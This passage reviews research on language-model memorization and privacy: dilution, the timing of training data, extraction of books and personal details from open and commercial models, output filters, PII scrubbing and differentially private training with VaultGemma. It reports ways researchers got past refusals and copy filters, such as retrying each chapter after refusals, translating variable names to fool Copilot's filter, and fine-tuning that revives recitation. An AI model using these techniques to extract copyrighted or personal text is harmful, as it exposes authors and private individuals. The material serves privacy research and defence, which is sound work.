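Inserting a book passage or biography once led to very little memorization. The larger model scored 0.54 on book passages inserted once in its training data, but a matching model trained without them scored 0.52, so most of the apparent signal came from chance differences between the groups. For biographies, the matching model scored 0.49, which leaves a small real effect. A single insertion had more effect on test questions. Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on three of the tests, including one of trivia.

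Some measures also detect memorization after fewer repetitions than others. With Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus gave noticeably higher probabilities to text it had seen four times, but word-for-word reproduction became measurable only at 16 repetitions. A developer who tests only for exact reproduction would miss the effect of four copies.

### Biographies in other words

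Each invented biography lists details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. Wei and colleagues tested whether a tester who knew part of a biography could recover the rest. For the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for close to 100% accuracy when the tester supplied most of the other details. Accuracy fell sharply when the tester knew only the name.

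They then replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases, so that the model never saw the same wording twice. In the easiest test, which supplied every detail but one and offered a list of possible answers, accuracy dropped from 100% to 89%. But when the prompt contained only a name, the larger model output more details after training on many paraphrases of each biography than after training on exact copies. Seeing a fact in many different sentences seems to make it easier for a model to retrieve the fact when the prompt is worded in a new way.

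This is compatible with Shilov and de Montjoye's finding that memorization depends much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. Wei and colleagues kept only paraphrases that contained every original detail, so the email address recurred exactly even though the sentences around it changed. Deduplication that looks for 50-token matches can't find a repeated string that short. When the team paraphrased exam questions instead, the models did no better than chance on the original questions.

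The team also included near-duplicates in one of their test sets by accident. The set, about sentences with omitted words, contained groups of items that shared a first sentence. These items passed the team's duplicate check, and random assignment put members of the same group at different repetition levels. Models trained on the planted text scored over 50% on items that were meant to be unseen, while models trained without it scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use this test set to study dilution.

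### Dilution

The larger corpus contained the same planted text as the smaller one, so each item was a fifth as frequent. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus needed more copies of an item to memorize it to the same degree. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data with more training text, alongside deduplication.

Dilution suits developers because they usually want more data anyway, and it doesn't require a filter that can identify sensitive text. But it did little to reduce memorization of heavily repeated passages. A passage of 1,000 characters is roughly 200 tokens, so 256 copies make up about one ten-millionth of a 500-billion-token corpus. The detector still detected such passages almost perfectly in models of both sizes.

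A larger model can also cancel the benefit of extra data. In the table, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a score of 0.73 on book passages with 16 copies, while the smaller model needed 64. Developers with more data often train larger models too. The extra data will also contain its own phone numbers and copied passages, so the model will have more sensitive text to leak, even though each old item becomes less exposed.

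### Putting sensitive text first

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, on 100 billion tokens each, to test whether it matters when the planted text appears in training. Two received all the planted text in either the first or the second half of training, and the other four received it in a single quarter.

When the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the team's tests detected no memorization of it in the finished model. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than if the same copies had been spread over the whole run. The team also tracked passages with 256 copies through training. Each time, memorization rose while copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped, and then declined. The team suggests that developers put sensitive data early in training.

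Earlier work on Pythia by Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, found little fading. They also cite a previous finding that a passage's position in the training data does not affect whether the model memorizes it. They examined the first 23 million of the 146 million sequences in a training run. When training finished, the 12-billion-parameter model could still complete 92% of the sequences it had memorized by the end of that stretch. It could also complete about as many again that it had not memorized at the earlier point.

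The likely explanation is that ordinary web text repeats during training. A license or advertisement that appears early in the Pile probably appears again later, exactly or with small changes, whereas Wei and colleagues confined every copy of their planted text to one part of the run. Ordering would then work only if the developer moved all copies and near-copies of a passage together, which requires the same matching that deduplication gets wrong.

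A developer who can find every version of a harmful passage could delete it instead. Ordering the training data is more useful for text that a model should learn from without reciting, such as novels or court records. But the evidence comes from only one small model size, and Wei and colleagues warn that their tests set only a lower limit on what a model has memorized. Passages that seem forgotten during training sometimes return later without the model seeing them again.

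Testing a small model first does not reliably show what a larger one will memorize. Biderman and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model had memorized 96% of the sequences memorized by the smallest, but these made up only 20% of what the largest had memorized. Even the model with 6.9 billion parameters, more than half the size of the largest, had memorized only four-fifths of the sequences that the largest had.

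## Books recovered from commercial models

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what was in the training data or had put it there themselves. They usually don't know what a commercial model was trained on, and data cleaning is only the first of several protections. The developer may also train the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter out copied passages before they reach the user. An attack on a commercial model tests all of these protections together. Researchers have still recovered large amounts of training text from such models, including nearly complete novels.

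### Ten thousand passages from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began with nine open models whose training data are public. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched that model's training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Depending on the model, they found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences. The attack on GPT-2 three years earlier had confirmed about 600 passages. Nasr and colleagues concluded that people had greatly underestimated how well the older attacks worked because they had been checking the output by hand.

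The team couldn't search the secret training data of some models, so they joined four public pretraining corpora into a nine-terabyte collection and searched that instead. They expected companies to have trained on many of the same web pages. In a sample of 494 ChatGPT outputs, the automatic search of this collection found copied text in only 70, while a manual web search found it in 150.

ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5 Turbo) looked safer under ordinary prompting than any other model in the study, with only 0.02% of its output tokens belonging to a match. The team then found an attack that raised the rate about 150-fold, and for $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal details. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tested, and they gave OpenAI 90 days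 to respond before publishing the attack.

The standard extraction test would not have revealed how much text ChatGPT had memorized. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of them, while a related OpenAI model without chat training completed 75%. Chat training had made the memorized text harder to extract but had not removed it from the weights.

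Data cleaning had not prevented much extraction either. The team estimated that about 6.8 million sequences could be extracted from each of the two larger Pythia models, even though one had been trained on deduplicated data. They attributed the lack of improvement to deduplication that was too coarse.

### A low average and a whole novel

A model can memorize very little of its training data on average and still contain an entire book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. They then calculated how much of the book fell within passages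 that the model would produce with at least a given probability.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on Books3, had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. But passages that the model would produce at least once in 100 attempts covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages that it would produce at least half the time covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the share covered at the once-in-100 threshold was 0.38%. Cooper and colleagues later recovered almost the whole Harry Potter book from the model by supplying only the book's first few words.

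Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, so the model gives a rough idea of what happens when a developer leaves them out. Researchers tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. Phi 4 could complete text in only four small areas of the book, all of them widely copied quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of omitting the book, but it suggests that omission protects text that appears nowhere else.

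### Four commercial models in 2025

Llama 3.1 70B, a plain text predictor, has no refusals or output filter. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four products that have such protections: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and were chosen for that reason.

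A book-length output always contains some errors, so the team used a score called near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in long matching runs. A program finds the runs of words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by one or two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. If those passages contain m matching words and the book has B words in total, then

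near-verbatim recall = m / B

An output with 3,200 such words from an 80,000-word book scores 4%. Paraphrases of the plot and scattered correct sentences score zero. The program can miss passages that the model outputs in the wrong order, so the score is more likely to be too low than too high.

For the first Harry Potter book, the team reports these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Refusals to overcome |
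|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

This book was an extreme case, since most attempts on the 11 in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984* and of two books in the public domain. As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in the training data, and recovered nothing.

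The team chose different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. Changing two settings altered Gemini's result considerably. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The team recovered more text from it when they attempted each chapter separately and retried after refusals.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025. Three months later, their method still worked on some of the systems, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. A company can change a model, its refusals or its output filter at any time, so these results may not hold for later models.

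### Why a much-quoted book survives deduplication

A model may memorize a famous novel more than other books even if the developer deletes duplicate files and keeps only one copy. Reviews, fan sites and study guides quote the novel on thousands of pages, and deduplication misses many of the short or slightly altered quotations.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found signs of such altered copies in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They searched two public web corpora, totaling over 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages they had recovered from 81 books. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the team ignored capitalization and punctuation. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web with different capitalization or punctuation, and deduplication by exact matching would miss those copies.

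Complete copies probably contributed as well. Of the 81 books, 80 are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. Liu and colleagues also found that the models tended to recall more of a book if it had more ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70). This correlation fits both explanations, because a popular book is likely to have both more quotations and more complete copies online.

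As long as the training data are secret, researchers can't tell from an attack which filter failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have memorized Harry Potter from copies that deduplication missed, from quotations, or from repeated training on one copy. The developer may also have wanted the book in the corpus, in which case no filter failed. According to Liu and colleagues, Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books to train its models.

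### Recall revived by fine-tuning

The passages in Liu and colleagues' web search came from a test of whether fine-tuning could make models recite books they normally would not. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into full prose. In the main experiment, they trained the models on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, so any text the models recalled from those books had to come from earlier training.

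Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest copied passage in the study exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had much less. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning brought out text the models had already memorized from real books.

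Cooper rejects that figure in the 2026 paper on misconceptions about extraction. The score behind it counts every match of at least five words, far below the usual minimum of about 37, and pools matches from 100 outputs for each passage. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, about half as long as the passages, with the same names and events in the same order. A capable model could produce many five-word matches just by rewording the summary. Liu and colleagues discarded matches that copied five consecutive words from the summary, but this does not catch matches that rearrange the summary's words.

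One of the study's own controls supports the objection. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on machine-written stories roughly tripled its score on *The Handmaid's Tale*, from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Cooper also objects that the team ran no test on books published after the models' training and did not report costs. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. A user would also need the original book to write the summaries and put the recovered fragments in order, so the output would be a poor substitute for buying it.

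In a revised version of the study, Liu and colleagues addressed some of this criticism by comparing books with outputs generated for unrelated books. The average score was 11%, compared with 49% in the Murakami experiment. But a summary of one book can't leak the wording of another, so the comparison doesn't test Cooper's main concern about the prompts.

The revised version also breaks the matches down by length. In the Murakami experiment, runs of fewer than ten words made up 77% of the matched text, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. Since the average score was 49%, the long runs covered only about 3% of a typical book. However, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of 50 words or more. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. Fine-tuning can therefore restore a model's recall of long passages from some famous books, but the evidence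 does not show that it does so for most books.

When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, a customer can therefore weaken the refusals without meaning to. The company's remaining protection is to check the model's outputs.

### Blocking copied output

An output filter compares the model's text with a list of protected passages. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a strict one in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds each token, a program checks whether the last ten tokens would then match a sequence on the list. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

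The list has to be quick to search, so the team stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally gives a false match but never misses a real one. They listed only sequences that recur in the training data, which let them fit the list for an 800-gigabyte corpus into 1.6 gigabytes.

The filter blocked every listed sequence, and the output became less similar to the training text. But the models still produced close copies, with changes such as a misspelling or an "&" in place of "and". When a filter removes the most probable token, the next most probable one is often a trivial variant, after which the model can return to the memorized text. In a 50-token passage, five such changes can break every ten-token match and leave the other 45 tokens unchanged. Checking shorter sequences would catch more copies but would also block ordinary phrases.

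GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar filter, which users could turn on to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues still got well-known code from it with the variable names translated into French. Even without special prompting, Copilot's suggestions sometimes passed the filter because their capitals or spacing differed from the original. A filter for exact copies also gives little protection against near-copies. More recently, Cooper and colleagues found passages that a model had practically no chance of reproducing exactly but would reproduce almost word for word more than 85% of the time.

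Google's filter for Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped some output. Ahmed and colleagues received empty replies with a notice about copied text, as did Liu and colleagues. But Ahmed and colleagues still recovered three-quarters of the Harry Potter book from that model. And anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter.

Blocking also leaves the memorized text in the weights, which may itself create legal liability. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court ruled that both the text a model outputs and the text memorized inside it can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

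## Scrubbing personal details from the data

Scrubbing is meant to keep personally identifiable information (PII) out of a model altogether. Before training starts, a program finds names, addresses and similar details in the training text and deletes or replaces them. Deduplication and output filters, by contrast, can both leave a person's phone number in the model. How well scrubbing works depends on how many details the program misses and whether it looks for the ones that matter.

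### How a scrubber finds a name

Most scrubbers combine two methods. Email addresses and credit card numbers have regular formats, so the program can find them with written patterns, such as some characters, an @ sign and a domain for an email address. Names and places have no such format, so the program finds them with a named entity recognizer, a small model trained on labelled examples to identify words that refer to people, places or organizations. "Washington" can be any of the three, so the recognizer uses the surrounding words to classify it. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, uses both methods.

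The program then deletes or replaces what it found. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, describe how the choice of replacement trades privacy against usefulness. Using the same mask for every detail hides the most, while a label such as "name" or "location" shows the model what kind of word is missing. A pseudonym that stays the same throughout the data preserves who did what, but an attacker who finds it in many sentences can combine the facts in them to identify the person.

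Recognizers miss some personal details. Lukas and colleagues cite a recall of 97% for names in clinical records and 80% for care unit numbers. If a corpus contained 10 million mentions of personal details, a scrubber with 95% recall would leave 500,000 of them in place.

For any one person, repetition makes this worse. If a phone number appears on k pages and the program has a 5% chance of missing it on each, the chance that at least one copy survives is

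P(at least one copy survives) = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a scrubber misses 5% of the numbers it should remove, the chance that at least one copy of a number survives is 5% when it appears on one page and 64% when it appears on 20. The second figure assumes that misses are independent, which they usually aren't. A scrubber that fails to recognize an unusual surname will probably miss it on every page, so some people get almost no protection while most are well covered.

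### Masked dosages and missed addresses

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how these errors vary by type of detail. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model extend each one into a longer conversation containing invented names, addresses and birth dates. Since they had planted the details, they knew what Presidio should find. The table shows Presidio's results on the medical conversations, where a mask counts as correct even if it has the wrong label. The legal results were almost identical.

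| Type of detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person's name | 69% | 100% |
| Location | 56% | 62% |
| Date | 13% | 100% |

A scrubber that finds every email address still left 38% of location mentions unmasked, including some street addresses and postal codes, according to Furukawa and Oprea's counts. It masked another 9% with the wrong label. They write that nearly half stayed unmasked, which slightly overstates their own figure.

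For dates, Presidio instead masked too much. It masked every birth date, but only 13% of the items it masked as dates were birth dates. Many of the others were unrelated numbers, such as medication quantities. Masking those numbers removes medical information from the training data without improving privacy.

Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model, on the original and the scrubbed conversations. Perplexity on new medical replies rose only from 2.37 to 2.47, which suggests little damage. But some requests need personal details, such as a letter to a doctor that includes the user's phone number. The model trained on the original data always answered these without a placeholder. The model trained on the scrubbed data did so for only 64% of the medical requests and 85% of the legal ones, because it had learned to write placeholders where names and numbers belong.

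### Identifying someone without a name

A scrubber with perfect recall would still leave many people identifiable. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. A rough calculation shows why. An average US postal code has about 8,000 residents, or about 4,000 of each gender. Eighty years contain about 29,000 possible birth dates, so most of those 4,000 people are the only one in their group with their birth date.

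A developer can add all three items to the scrubber's list, but no list covers everything that might identify a person. A hospital record with no name may still describe a rare disease, an unusual accident and a job that only one person in the town has. Lukas and colleagues point out that no publicly available recognizer marks descriptions of a person's appearance.

### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

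Lukas and colleagues ran what is still the standard comparison of scrubbing with differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can change the model. It is an older baseline that used GPT-2 models with at most 1.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on three datasets: judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of dentists, therapists and other healthcare providers.

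The researchers tested three attacks, which differ in what the attacker already knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the data and samples text from the model to look for personal details. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from the data with a detail masked and tries to fill the gap. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. The researchers ignored any detail the model could already produce before fine-tuning, such as a celebrity's name.

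The table shows the results for the court judgments and GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

| Measure | Undefended | Private training | Scrubbed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Masked names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer inferred from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Detecting training sentences (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
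| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Scrubbing appears to stop all three attacks (1% is what random guessing among 100 candidates would achieve), but the zeros partly result from how leakage was measured. Lukas and colleagues used the same recognizers to scrub the data and to find PII in the output. If a recognizer misses a name in a judgment, the name stays in the training data, and the recognizer will probably miss it again when the model repeats it. The team acknowledges this and concludes that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage.

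Scrubbing also did much less than private training to hide which documents the model had trained on. A detector still scored 0.82 on the scrubbed model. If the training data are the records of cancer patients, knowing that someone's record was among them reveals that they had cancer.

Private training left some PII exposed because its guarantee applies to each record separately, and a person's details may appear in many records. Lukas and colleagues found that PII with twice as many mentions leaked about twice as often. Kandpal and colleagues found a much steeper, roughly cubic rise for whole passages in pretraining data. Lukas and colleagues do not explain the difference.

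Both defenses made the model worse at predicting new judgments, although part of the scrubbed model's increase in perplexity reflects the missing names. Masking PII in the undefended model's output also raised its perplexity, from 9 to 14.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) attacked six small models, including Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models, all fine-tuned on the same court judgments. Without a defense, the models leaked between 3% and 11% of the names, locations and mentions of race in the data. Private training kept leakage below 6% for every model but multiplied perplexity by 1.5 to 7.9, compared with about 1.6 in the 2023 experiment.

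A scrubbed document can even help an attacker if the model trained on the original. Furukawa and Oprea tried to recover people's home cities from a model fine-tuned on their unscrubbed medical data. Given only a name, their attack listed the right city among 50 guesses 15.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the model before fine-tuning. Given the whole conversation with personal details removed, it succeeded 22.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% before fine-tuning. A hospital that publishes redacted records and trains a model on the full ones would therefore give attackers useful prompts. Birth dates were much harder to recover, with success rates below 3%.

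### Invented drugs in patient records

To measure how scrubbing affects facts that no recognizer is built to detect, researchers need to know exactly which facts are in the data. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each listing a drug with a made-up name, such as "Mabsartinib", to represent any unusual fact about a patient. They inserted these added records between 1 and 64 times and fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 4B and gpt-oss-20b.

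The team compared scrubbing and private training with rewriting, in which another language model rewords every record before training. In the ordinary version, the rewriter had to preserve every medical fact. In the privacy-aware version, it had to invent plausible replacements for any details rare enough to identify the patient and leave common details unchanged.

To test for leakage, the team gave each fine-tuned model a patient's record up to the invented drug's name, then ranked that name against 6,300 other made-up names by the probability the model gave each one. The table shows how often the correct name ranked first. A model that had not seen the records never ranked it first.

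| Training method | Qwen3.5 4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbed records | 87% | 68% |
| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| Private training on the original records | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference. The scrubber, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, doesn't target drug names, so leaving them in was not a malfunction. In one record, it masked the patient's name, address and social security number but left her age, ethnicity and exact birth date, as well as mentions of a miscarriage, heart surgery and a criminal record.

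Ranking first is a sensitive measure, but the models could also output the names outright. After training on scrubbed records, Qwen3.5 4B produced a drug name about 7% of the time if it had seen the name once, and about 94% of the time if it had seen it 64 times. After privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, the probability was negligible for a typical record, though a few names still leaked. With 16 copies of each record, for example, the model produced one drug name 0.5% of the time.

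Zhao and colleagues favor privacy-aware rewriting because it only slightly reduced the models' ability to predict new records, while private training reduced it more. But rewriting has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and its success depends on the rewriter. When Qwen3.5 4B did the privacy-aware rewriting instead of GPT-5.5, the model trained on those rewrites ranked the true drug first for 24% of patients. Rewriting also introduces false information, as when GPT-5.5 replaced a patient's coronary bypass with a different heart procedure. Such changes may not matter for a model that only needs to learn what records look like, but they would matter for one that has to learn which treatments go together.

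### Deleting one address can expose another

Developers often remove only some personal details from their training data, because scrubbers usually miss some and individual people can ask a company to delete theirs. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that removing some people's details can change what the model reveals about others.

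Researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron data into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, after checking that GPT-2 XL had not already memorized them. They then made ten versions of the dataset, containing from 10% to 100% of the addresses in steps of 10%. Each larger version included all the addresses in the smaller ones. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL on each version and gave all ten models the same 25,000 prompts.

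The model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283, about five times as many. Part of that increase came from addresses that were already in the smaller dataset. The team compared all 45 possible pairs of its ten models, counting how many addresses from the pair's smaller dataset each model revealed. In 41 pairs, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of those in the smaller dataset. The largest increase was more than sevenfold. The pairs overlap, so they are not 45 independent tests, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

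Shared fragments of text, such as names, seem to be the main cause. In a related experiment, Borkar and colleagues tracked 177 addresses that a model did not reveal just after training on them but did reveal after later training on other text. When they repeated the later training without text containing matching names, the model revealed only 10 of the addresses. Training on one John's address apparently makes it easier for the model to complete another John's.

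To imitate deletion requests, the team collected every address a model revealed, deleted those from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but the same prompts now produced addresses that the first model had not revealed. The team had to repeat the process four times before no more addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because retraining involves randomness, the team also trained five comparison models without deleting anything. In all five trials, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than the comparison models.

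The newly exposed addresses were already close to leaking from the first model, which gave them unusually high probabilities. Deleting the most exposed addresses seems to have allowed the next most exposed ones to leak.

Retraining without the data is the most thorough way for a company to handle deletion requests, and in this experiment it protected the people who asked. But other people's exposure may change, so the company would have to test the new model for all the remaining people's details, including those the old model never revealed. Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, which are unusually likely to share fragments because so many contain common first names. Random strings such as account numbers may behave differently.

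### From small private datasets to the web

All the leakage rates above come from fine-tuning on small private datasets, and they probably overstate the risk of leaking a detail that appears once in a pretraining corpus. Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,340 records, so each record was a noticeable share of the data. In the Hubble experiments, a biography inserted once among 500 billion tokens left only a faint trace. Nobody has shown that the ripple effect found by Borkar and colleagues occurs at that scale.

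The scrubbers' errors carry over better, because they depend on the text and the recognizer rather than on the stage of training. A web corpus is likely to be harder to scrub than court judgments, since it mixes many formats and languages. Unlike a hospital, a developer scrubbing web text also has to decide whose names to keep, since a model trained with every name masked couldn't say who wrote *Hamlet*.

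In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much personally identifiable information remained in CommonPool after its makers had tried to protect privacy. CommonPool contains 12.8 billion captioned images collected from the web for training image models. Its makers ran a face detector over the images so that the download program could blur the detected faces, but they did not scrub names from the captions or documents from the images. Hong and colleagues counted cases in a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million images) and scaled up the results.

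By one estimate, the face detector missed at least 100 million faces. Its makers had measured its recall, the share of faces it finds, at about 91%. A small set of images had captions that linked a full name with a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of the 139 that showed faces, the detector had missed 20.

The team also found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses and social security numbers. To count résumés, they searched the text in the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and inspected 3,634 results by hand. Of these, 805 were legible and looked genuine, and the team matched 168 to real people through LinkedIn profiles or other pages. That implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the whole dataset. Many gave home addresses or phone numbers, and some listed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

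Hong and colleagues used Presidio to find possible personal details but had to check the results by hand, because it also flagged random strings of digits as identity or account numbers. They call their totals lower bounds because their searches missed documents with other wording. They did not train or attack a model, so the audit measures the personal details in the data a developer would train on, not whether a model would leak them.

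Taking a document off the web does not fully remove it from a dataset like CommonPool, which is distributed as a list of links with captions. By April 2025, about 21% of the links in a sample of the dataset no longer worked, but the captions for those images were still there, along with any names in them. One image of a military document with a social security number appeared to come from its owner's social media account, but CommonPool's link led to a copy on another site, which would have stayed online if the owner had deleted the original.

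## Training with a privacy guarantee: VaultGemma

A scrubber protects only the details it recognizes, but differentially private training limits what a model can learn from any single record, whatever that record contains. In the fine-tuning experiments on patient records, private training stopped leaks that scrubbing missed, but it reduced the models' quality. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that it had trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier private models had at most hundreds of millions of parameters.

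### What epsilon and delta limit

Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the data are random, so the same data could produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of those results. Let A be a training procedure, D and D′ any two datasets that differ in one record, and O any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of D, D′ and O,

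Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Including a record in training can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without the record, plus a small allowance, δ, for rare failures. Developers often set δ to roughly one divided by the number of records. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and when ε is zero, e^ε is 1, so including the record raises the probability by at most δ. The limit holds whatever an attacker does with the finished model, including downloading the weights and fine-tuning them.

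Suppose an attacker knows someone's area code and has to guess the other seven digits of the phone number. A blind guess succeeds one time in 10 million, and a model trained without the number can't improve on that. If the number appears in one of VaultGemma's training sequences, the model's epsilon of 2 means the attacker's chance rises by a factor of at most e², to about 7.4 in 10 million, setting delta aside.

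The guarantee is much weaker for secrets with few possible values. An attacker who has narrowed a diagnosis to ten equally likely candidates starts with a 10% chance of guessing correctly, and the same factor allows that chance to rise to as much as 74%.

### Clipping, noise and the privacy account

Developers usually achieve this with private gradient descent. In ordinary training, a program repeatedly computes a gradient, which lists how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The private version picks a random batch of about B records and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one. It then clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer. With C set to 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to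 every entry of the sum, and divides by the batch size:

g = (1/B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

It uses g to adjust the weights and repeats the process with a new batch.

Clipping is necessary because an unusual record can produce a very large gradient, and the noise would have to be just as large to hide it. Once no gradient is longer than C, the developer knows how much noise is enough to hide any record.

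The noise also obscures patterns the developer wants the model to learn, so private training needs huge batches. If thousands of sequences in a batch push the weights in the same direction, their combined gradient is much larger than the noise. A pattern found in only one sequence isn't reinforced this way.

Every training step reveals a little about the records in its batch, so a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon and delta for the whole run. Choosing batches at random keeps the total down, because a step reveals nothing about records outside its batch. Developers normally set a target epsilon and delta, choose the batch size and number of steps, and use the accountant to calculate the least noise that meets the target.

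### A billion parameters

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, gives a privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team used the training data of Google's Gemma 2 27B, about 13 trillion tokens that Google had already filtered to remove certain personal information. They trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch.

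That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. It is about nine times the number used to pretrain Olmo 3, although the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 times as many parameters as VaultGemma.

The team measured memorization by running the standard 50-token test on about a million samples of training text, and they counted an ending as memorized even if up to 10% of its tokens were changed. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested showed some, though the newer ones showed less.

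The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
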